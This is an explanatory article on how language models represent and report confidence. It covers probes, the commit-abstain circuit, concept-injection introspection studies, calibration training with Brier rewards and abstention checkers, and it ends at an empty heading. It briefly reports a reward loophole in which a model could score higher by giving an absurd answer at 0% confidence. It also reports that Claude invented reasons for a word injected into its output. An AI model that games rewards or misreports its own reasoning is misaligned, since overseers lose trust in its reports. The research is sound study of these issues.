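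The main argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that these would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated place using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps by using internal credences about where things are. Sceptics reply that the model may only have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough to predict the right words. Keeling and Street consider credences plausible but the evidence inconclusive. The argument also assumes that a state counts as a credence because of its function rather than its material, since otherwise a computer couldn't have the same kind of state as a brain.

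Even if models have credences, measuring them is hard. In a made-up example, a user asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model assigns these probabilities to the next token: "Yes" 50%, "Absolutely" 10%, "No" 15%, "Probably" 20% and "triangle" 5%. Keeling and Street examine three ways of turning such probabilities into a credence.

| Rule | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 50% | Ignores "Absolutely", which means the same |
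| Add up all the words for yes | 60% | Yes and no together make only 75% |
| Divide that by the total for yes and no | 60/75 = 80% | Ignores "Probably", which also expresses a degree of confidence |

There is no obvious way to combine a 60% chance of writing "Yes" or "Absolutely" with a 20% chance of writing "Probably". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change all the probabilities, though the claim is the same. If we count repeated answers instead, the counts depend on the decoding settings. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting shares of answers match the model's credences.

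These objections matter less for calibration than for finding out what a model believes, because a score that matches the frequency of right answers is useful whether or not it measures a belief. We can also test the four levels without settling the dispute.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In an early test at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used two measures. For the first, P(True), the model answers a question and is then given a new prompt to judge that answer. P(True) is the probability it gives to the answer being true. The team found encouraging performance and calibration on varied tasks, and the results improved with model size. In later tests by Farquhar and colleagues, however, a self-rating of this kind separated right answers from wrong ones less well than semantic entropy did.

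The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, independent of any particular answer. The team trained models to predict it from the question. A trained model might give 98% for the capital of France and 2% for the birthday of an obscure chemist. The predictions rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for a mathematical problem. Adding a document doesn't change the subject, so this suggests that the models had learned more than which subjects are easy.

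On new kinds of task, the models could still partly predict what they knew, but P(IK) was poorly calibrated, so the results fell short of the fourth level. The models had also been given extra training to make this prediction, and Nakkiran and colleagues likewise trained an adapter to predict a model's own answers. Such training can show that the information is available, but not that an ordinary model uses it when it answers.

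### Reading the internal state with a probe

For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right.

To build one, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, records the activations h at the last token of each question, and notes whether the answer was right. A program then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make this formula fit the results as well as possible:

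probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the formula would give 73%. The network doesn't change.

The researcher must then test the probe on questions it wasn't trained on. A layer may have 4,096 activations, and with fewer training examples than that, some choice of probe weights will fit almost any set of labels, including random ones.

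Probes often pass this test. On TruthfulQA, the classifiers in *The Confidence Manifold* used internal states to separate right answers from wrong ones far better than semantic entropy did. But a successful probe meets only the second requirement, because the researcher supplied the probe's weights. The network itself may not compute the same weighted sum or respond to it, so the information the probe extracts may have no effect on the model's output.

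A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with truth. If a researcher trained one on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", it might learn how often the names occur together, and would then rate "Paris is not in France" as true. Keeling and Street raise the more philosophical worry that a probe could predict truth by detecting an attitude other than belief, such as desire, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth. One of the works they cite for the success of probes is by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who also wrote *Still no lie detector for language models*.

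To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this for the choice between answering a question and declining to. They used ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, and drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definite answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing.

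Before the model writes anything, the team looks at its scores for the first token. They sort the vocabulary into tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and all the others. The margin is

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 (4B) had a margin of +3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as probable under the softmax as its best abstaining token (e^3.25). The margin is based on only one token, but its sign matched what the model did in its full response in 97.6% of cases.

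Nguyen and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of answerable questions with margins above the cutoff against the same share for unanswerable questions. The area under it is the measure of discrimination from earlier sections, which here is the probability that a random answerable question has a larger margin than a random unanswerable one.

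Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 6, 3 and −1, three unanswerable ones have margins of 4, −2 and −5, and the model answers whenever the margin is positive. The answerable question has the larger margin in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. The model wrongly answers one unanswerable question and wrongly declines one answerable question. Adding 10 to every margin leaves the AUROC at 0.78 but makes the model answer every question. A good AUROC therefore shows that the margin helps distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but not that the model abstains at the right point.

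The AUROC averaged 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue, and was above chance for all 30 combinations of model and question set. Since the margin is computed from the internal state, the state must contain information about whether a question is answerable. Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% in Qwen 9B to 41% in Gemma 4B.

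Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge, in which the model answers despite internal signs that it shouldn't. But the models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so their errors weren't mainly in one direction. Making them more cautious across the board would have reduced the number of questions they wrongly answered but increased the number they wrongly declined.

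### How the parts of the network contribute

Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes the information at a single token. Each head and perceptron adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. If we treat the final rescaling step as fixed, the margin is a constant plus one contribution from each of these parts. Positive contributions push towards answering and negative ones towards abstaining.

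The team followed these contributions through the network. For about the first 80% of the way, their total favoured answering, whether the model eventually gave a wrongful answer or correctly abstained. In the correct abstentions, the total then fell sharply below zero. In the wrongful answers, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to make the model abstain.

To find the parts responsible, they gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained the gates, but not the network, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to shut every gate. They classed a part as favouring answers if its gate stayed open under pressure to shut, and as favouring abstention if its gate stayed shut under pressure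 to open. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of the parts. The answering group tended to come earlier in the network.

Amplifying the output of either group changed the models' decisions.

| Parts amplified, by a moderate factor | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering group | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining group | 19.7% | 41.5% |

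These parts therefore have a causal effect, as the third level requires. But the two error rates add up to about 62 points in every row, so amplification reduced one error only by increasing the other by about the same amount. With much stronger amplification, the answering group nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions. The abstaining group couldn't do the same for wrongful answers, even at 1,000 times its normal strength.

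Removing the answering group changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what the group's name suggests. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the team removed the same number of random parts. The way the team sorted the parts may explain the shift toward answering, because the gates respond to the difference between a part's contributions to the two kinds of question, not to the direction in which it pushes. Here are three hypothetical parts that illustrate this.

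| Push on answerable questions | Push on unanswerable questions | Does keeping it help separate them? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | Yes | Answering |
| 0 | −3 | Yes | Answering |
| −3 | −1 | No | Abstaining |

The part in the middle row pushes towards abstaining where it should, but it ends up in the answering group. Removing a group with many such parts would make a model answer more unanswerable questions and distinguish them less clearly from answerable ones. The running totals are therefore stronger evidence that correction comes too late than the order in which the two groups appear.

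For the fourth level, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide whether to abstain, using only the contributions of these parts. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A simple linear formula achieved most of this gain. They also tested semantic entropy on the same task, where its average AUROC was only 0.53. This isn't very surprising, because a model that declines to answer in every sample is consistent and so has low entropy.

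Without retraining, the small network also did better than the margin on two other question sets, in all ten models and in two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. On one set, SelfAware, average accuracy was 76% with the network and 67% with the margin. Information about answerability therefore carries over to new questions to some extent. But the more accurate decisions came from an added network, and the models used less of this information in their own decisions.

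The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the material given. It doesn't test whether models can detect that they never learned an answer that does exist, such as an obscure person's birthday. It also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most of the hallucinations discussed so far.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

The margin is measured before the first token. A model might also use its internal state afterwards, by comparing a token in the text with what it had been about to write. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

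In one experiment, a researcher showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own reply, then asked whether that answer was intentional or an accident. Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

The model could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and working out afresh that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by checking the word against activations from before it appeared. To find out which, Lindsey changed those earlier activations. He recorded the network's activations when the prompt was about bread, subtracted the average over 100 other words, and added the difference to the activations at the sentence. With this "bread" vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and even made up a reason for having thought of it.

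Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and with several controls:

- The vector for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so the change depended on the match between the vector and the inserted word.
- Adding the right vector after the inserted word, at the question about whether it was an accident, didn't have the effect either.
- He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the vector hadn't simply overwritten it.

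Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many of the other models showed it to some extent. The effect peaked slightly more than halfway through the network.

This is good evidence that Claude's answer depends on its earlier activations, but it is less clear that those activations contain a plan to say a particular word. The vector might instead make bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" looks like a reasonable reply when the model evaluates it again. Lindsey describes possibilities ranging from rereading the raw text to recalling an intention. He also warns that he used only one or a few prompt templates per experiment, and that injected vectors do not occur in training or ordinary use.

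An inserted word resembles an unlucky draw by the sampler, because both leave a token in the text that the model was unlikely to choose. But a random word is much easier to notice than a plausible error. The toy model in the first section gave "Sydney" a probability of 24.5%, so a check for unlikely tokens might miss it. Claude also gave its verdict only when asked, so the test doesn't show that it would have corrected the word unprompted.

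### Replications and their limits

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have used open models. They have mostly repeated a related experiment from the same paper, in which Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported one when he hadn't injected one.

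Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each result, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and named the right concept in 13.9%. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

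Other controls weaken even this conclusion. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model. At one of the better layers, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald still see some real detection at that layer.

One of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments is similar to the test with inserted words. Where the model would normally acknowledge the instructions with "Ok", they made it say the name of the concept instead. Without an injection, neither model ever reported a thought, so an out-of-place word in its own output wasn't enough to make either model give a false report. But Lederman and Mahowald didn't ask whether the model had meant to say the word, so the experiment wasn't a replication of Lindsey's result.

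*Introspection or entropy*, a more sceptical analysis of 14 open models, compares how far an injection shifts the scores towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts and on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". Counting answers can miss such a shift, because a model in which "yes" moves from 10 points behind "no" to 6 points behind still almost always answers no. Averaged over the models, the two shifts were almost equal (a difference of 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163), although in single models they differed by several points in either direction. The injections tended to make any confident answer less confident, which can look like detection when the usual answer is no.

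A researcher who writes as vgel objected that this analysis left the injection running while the model answered. In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues apply the injection only to an earlier part of the conversation and stop it before the question, so any effect on the answer must come from what the network kept from that earlier part. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point with a plain prompt. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9%, while false positives went up by only 0.6%.

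The model could also pick the concept out of a list of nine better than chance, which a general bias towards "yes" can't explain. At its best layer, the scores contained 1.36 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time. Both signals were strongest shortly before the end of the network and fell sharply in the last two layers, so the model's written answers showed much less than its internal state contained. The team doesn't know what causes the drop. Post-training is one possibility, but Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest in post-trained assistants, and Lindsey's base models showed no net ability to detect injections. Post-training may therefore bring out this ability even though it often makes a model's probabilities less calibrated.

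## Whether a model can say how sure it is

Most users can't sample a model 50 times or train a probe on its activations, but they can ask it to write how sure it is as a percentage. Any chat model will provide this stated confidence, even if its developer keeps the token probabilities private. The percentage it writes isn't one of those probabilities.

### A percentage is sampled text

Suppose the toy model from the first section has answered "Canberra", which had a probability of 66.5%, and the user asks for its confidence. The network computes a new distribution for the token after "Confidence:". If we treat each percentage as a single token, it might give "90%" a probability of 50%, "95%" a probability of 30% and "70%" a probability of 20%. The decoder draws "90%". The model had a 66.5% chance of writing this answer and a 50% chance of writing this confidence, and the architecture doesn't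 make either figure match the 90% the user reads. If the decoder had drawn "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", it could still have drawn "90%" for the confidence.

Pretraining doesn't connect these numbers either. It rewards a model for predicting the percentage a writer gave, which reflects the writer's knowledge rather than the model's.

Still, the percentage has some basis in the model's internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B forms a signal of its confidence just after its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating, and that this signal contains more information than the token probabilities. But the extra information may not be about whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3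 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B, without letting them reason in writing. Each model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. In a separate step, it had to choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

Depending on the model and the questions, a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one 51% to 68% of the time. The probability of the chosen option was higher for a right answer 62% to 80% of the time. On one question set, more than 98% of Gemma 4's ratings were 100. The ratings usually predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. When Kumaran removed the part of a rating that the token probabilities could account for, the rest still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how likely a model is to stand by its answer.

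### Before or after the answer

A percentage written before the answer refers to something different from one written after it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two as

confidence before = P(right | question)

confidence after = P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

Confidence stated before answering is an average over all the answers the model might sample. For the toy model, the right confidence to state is 66.5%, because plain sampling produces "Canberra" that often. If the decoder then draws "Sydney", the user sees 66.5% next to a wrong answer, although that figure was the chance of drawing "Canberra".

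A percentage written after the answer can take that answer into account. But the answer is part of the prefix, and the model may continue with text that supports it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then let it change its answer, sometimes after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed 13.1% of its answers when the first answer was in the prompt, and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Part of this difference is chance, since a model without its first answer in the prompt has to sample a new one. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the two options, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about written percentages.

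On balance, seeing its own answer seems to help a model say how sure it is. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked two commercial models twice for their confidence as a percentage, first with an instruction not to solve the problem yet, and again after they had answered. Discrimination in this table is again how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

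| Model and subject | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 57% | 61% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 68% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 72% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 66% | 70% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 77% | 70% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 50% | 79% | 0.19 | 0.11 |

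Most of the changes in discrimination are small compared with the variation between runs. The clear exception is Claude on mathematics, where the percentage discriminated no better than chance before the model worked through the problem. This fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that models usually can't predict which answer a chain of thought will reach.

The ECE columns are a poor guide to ordinary use because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. A model that is calibrated at 95% on ordinary school mathematics would look overconfident by 30 points on a set with 65% right answers. The discrimination columns are more informative because discrimination doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers.

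### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. Models write an answer followed by a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the results table lists each model's calibration error beside its accuracy. The figures below, in percentage points, are Scale AI's from 18 February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the highest average confidence the model could have stated.

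| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The more accurate models have much lower calibration errors, but most of that improvement could come from giving more right answers, with hardly any change in the percentages they write. A model that wrote "95%" after every answer would have a calibration error of about 89 points at Llama's accuracy and 49 at Gemini's.

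The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Its makers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, and this selection makes similar models look overconfident. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that this was true of around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Accuracy has risen since February. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, so the calibration errors in the table describe an earlier generation of models.

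### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A developer can make stated confidence more informative by rewarding it during training. The reward has to be highest when the model states its actual chance of being right, and the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, has this property. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

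p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by stating a different number. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic one used in pretraining. Other penalties look reasonable but aren't proper, as the last column shows for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

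| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 90% confidence instead of 60% raises the expected Brier penalty by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the model would minimize its expected penalty by always claiming certainty in such an answer.

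During training, the model receives only a reward that depends on whether each answer was right. It is never given its chance of being right. If it can't distinguish among 100 questions and gets 60 right, the calculation from the tea and coffee example shows that 60% is the best number to write for all of them.

### Training with the Brier score

A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by combining the usual reward for a right answer with the Brier penalty:

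reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

The expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the honest q = p is still best and gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for the absurd answer.

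Damani and colleagues note that not every proper scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, honestly reported at 60% confidence, would score 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07 on average. A deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score higher, at 0. This happens whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

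They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The team removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the trained model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

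| Training and method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a written analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR without the written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

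RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning increased it. A classifier of the same size, trained separately to judge the first model's answers, came fairly close to RLCR. The main advantage of RLCR is therefore that a single model can both answer the question and estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

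In every comparison in the table, asking for a written analysis of uncertainty lowered the ECE, but changing the reward lowered it much more. Damani and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which reasoning models became better calibrated when they reviewed their own reasoning, but deeper reasoning sometimes made them more overconfident. Stated confidence can also change when the reasoning stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked for a confidence in each of a set of partly finished chains of thought, with and without additional context in the prompt, and the average confidence was higher with the additional context.

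Finlay and colleagues at Cohere repeated the RLCR training with two of the company's own models, which had 7 and 30 billion parameters. On mathematics problems like those in training, the ECE was 0.092 for the smaller model and 0.029 for the larger, compared with 0.211 and 0.162 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, which is very unlike the training problems, the smaller model was right only 4.9% of the time after RLCR and had an ECE of 0.546, so its average stated confidence could have been close to 60%. Its ECE after ordinary training was even worse, at 0.789, and a user would have had little reason to trust either version's percentages.

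Their own method, CALIBER, has the model state a confidence both before and after its answer, and trains each toward a different target. If 7 out of 10 attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first confidence is 70% in all ten attempts. The target for the second is 100% in the seven successful attempts and 0% in the other three. This training lowered the smaller model's ECE on SimpleQA to 0.296. But on the three sets of unfamiliar questions, that model's confidence rose on average by only 5 points after a right answer and fell by less than 4 after a wrong one, so seeing its own answer did little to help it judge whether the answer was right.

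A confidence score can also have a low ECE and still be useless. When Finlay and colleagues trained the larger model to state its confidence only before answering, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, but its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones only 51% of the time. It was much like the forecaster who states the same chance of rain every day. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this line of work by using stated confidence in both the reasoning and the answer, with a Brier reward.

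### Confidence in a longer text

A single percentage isn't enough for a paragraph that makes ten claims, some nearly certain and others doubtful. The model has to express its uncertainty in the text, in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", which have no fixed numerical value. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the reader's forecasts instead of the phrases. A model is linguistically calibrated for a given reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts about related questions after reading its text.

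Suppose a model writes "The bridge probably opened in 1932, though it may have been 1930". A reader asked for the year might then give 1932 a probability of 70% and 1930 a probability of 25%. If this reader's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the model's use of "probably" is calibrated for that reader. A more trusting reader might take the same sentence to mean that 1932 is 95% likely, and for that reader the model would be overconfident.

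Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps:

1. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from the base model, and had another language model combine them into one paragraph whose confidence statements matched how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would say so in numbers or words. They then fine-tuned the base model on these summaries, which taught it to write down something close to its semantic confidence.
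2. They used reinforcement learning to reward text that led a reader to good forecasts. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

In the bridge example, the reward is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the bridge opened in 1932 and ln 0.25 = −1.39 if it opened in 1930. A flat statement that it opened in 1932 might lead the reader to give 1930 a probability of only 1%, and the reward would then be −4.61 if 1930 was the right year. The logarithm doesn't create the loophole that Damani and colleagues warn about. The reader has to forecast the answer to a fixed question, so the writer can't improve its score by substituting an answer that is certain to be wrong.

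The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate, in both human and automated evaluations. The improvement carried over to scientific questions, biomedical questions and biographies, none of which the model had trained on. The model is small and old, though, and the result depends on the evaluation's readers interpreting phrases such as "fairly sure" the way actual users do.

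### Deciding which answers to show

Often the user needs only a decision about whether to show the answer or say "I don't know", rather than a percentage. A developer can train the model to make this choice, or leave the model unchanged and add a program that checks its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (7 October 2026). For a required confidence t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. As with the penalties proposed for benchmarks, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t.

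The checking program was a copy of the same model with a small trained adapter. It took a question and a proposed answer and compared its scores for the tokens "True" and "False", so its confidence was a token probability rather than a written percentage. The team trained it on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions and calibrated its output on another 500 questions. They compared it with a simpler filter that used the original model's scores for "True" and "False", calibrated on the same 500 questions. The team tested both on the same set of answers to 2,000 new questions.

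| Required confidence | Program | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Simple filter | 40.2% | 23.0% |
| 65% | Trained checker | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 85% | Simple filter | 0.1% | 0% |
| 85% | Trained checker | 20.9% | 11.3% |

Averaged over the two thresholds, the checker answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and the share of wrong answers among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. At the 65% threshold, the checker answered about as many questions as the filter with fewer errors. At 85%, the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, while the checker answered about a fifth of them and kept its error rate below the permitted 15%.

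The team also trained the model itself, running four versions of reinforcement learning three times each, but none had a higher average score than the simple filter. The differences between the versions were inconclusive. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If none of them is an abstention, a right answer scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one whatever the value of t, so the model learns nothing about how cautious to be. These runs were short and used only 504 questions, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to abstain.

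The checker also did much worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At a required confidence of 65%, 45.7% of the answers it showed were wrong, whereas a calibrated checker would have kept this below 35%. Its average score over both thresholds was lower than if it had never answered. Some answers marked wrong were right but worded differently from the official answer. Correcting the cases a human reviewer had checked brought the average score close to zero, but not above it.

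## Why standard decoding never takes a token back

A program that checks a model's answers can show a finished answer or withhold it. If only one word of a long answer is wrong, it would be less wasteful to delete that word and continue from there. Standard decoding never does this, no matter how improbable the word was.

### One pass through the loop

The toy model from the first section gave three possible continuations of "The capital of Australia is": Canberra at 66.5%, Sydney at 24.5% and Melbourne at 9%. To write the next word, the network and the decoder go through these steps:

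1. The network processes the last token of the prefix, "is", and computes the next-token distribution.
2. In the same pass, each layer stores two lists of numbers for that position, a key and a value. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on this position, and the value is the information they get from it.
3. The decoder draws a token, say "Sydney", and appends it to the text.
4. The network takes "Sydney" as its next input, and the steps repeat until the decoder draws the marker that ends the text.

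The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that without this cache, the network would have to recompute attention over all the previous tokens at every step, and the work per step would grow with the square of the text's length. With the cache, it grows in proportion to the length. At 1,000 tokens, a step takes roughly a thousand comparisons with the cache and a million without it.

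The decoder makes the draw in step 3 outside the network, using a pseudo-random number that the network never receives. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the draw is random only in a limited sense, because the decoder produces the same output every time if the weights, text, settings, numerical environment and state of the random number generator are the same.

This loop can only add tokens to the end of the text. The cache also only grows. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the model's memory and notes that an ordinary model updates it only by appending the new token's keys and values. When the model adds "Sydney", the entries for "The capital of Australia is" stay the same.

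### What reaches the next step

After sampling a token, the decoder discards the distribution. "Sydney" then enters the network as the same list of numbers whether its probability was 24.5%, 51% or 99%. That probability doesn't appear in the text or in the network's input.

Much of the computation behind the distribution remains available, though. The keys and values stored at "is" come from the same pass that favoured Canberra, and every later token can attend to them. Models seem to make some use of this stored information. When Lindsey altered the activations that came before an inserted word, Claude often changed its answer about whether it had meant to say that word.

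To find out how much the discarded distribution is worth, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, fed part of it back. A network normally takes in a token as an embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. They replaced it with a weighted average of all the tokens' embeddings, using

weight of token i = [H × pᵢ + (β + 1 − H) × dᵢ] / (β + 1)

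where pᵢ is the token's probability, dᵢ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others, β is a setting, and H is the entropy of the distribution divided by its largest possible value. For the toy model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and β = 1, H is 0.077. If the decoder drew "Sydney", the next input would be 97.1% Sydney, 2.6% Canberra and 0.3% Melbourne. The printed text would still say "Sydney".

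Across four open models and four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average and never lowered it. Feeding back the distribution without giving the drawn token extra weight usually lowered accuracy. It cut QwQ-32B's programming score from 76.3% to 53.4%. On two of the benchmarks, Zhuang and colleagues reported the best result from many settings, and they tried six times as many settings for their method as for ordinary sampling, so those gains are probably a little inflated. Discarding the distribution therefore seems to reduce these models' accuracy, but not by much.

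### Why a sampler has nothing to correct

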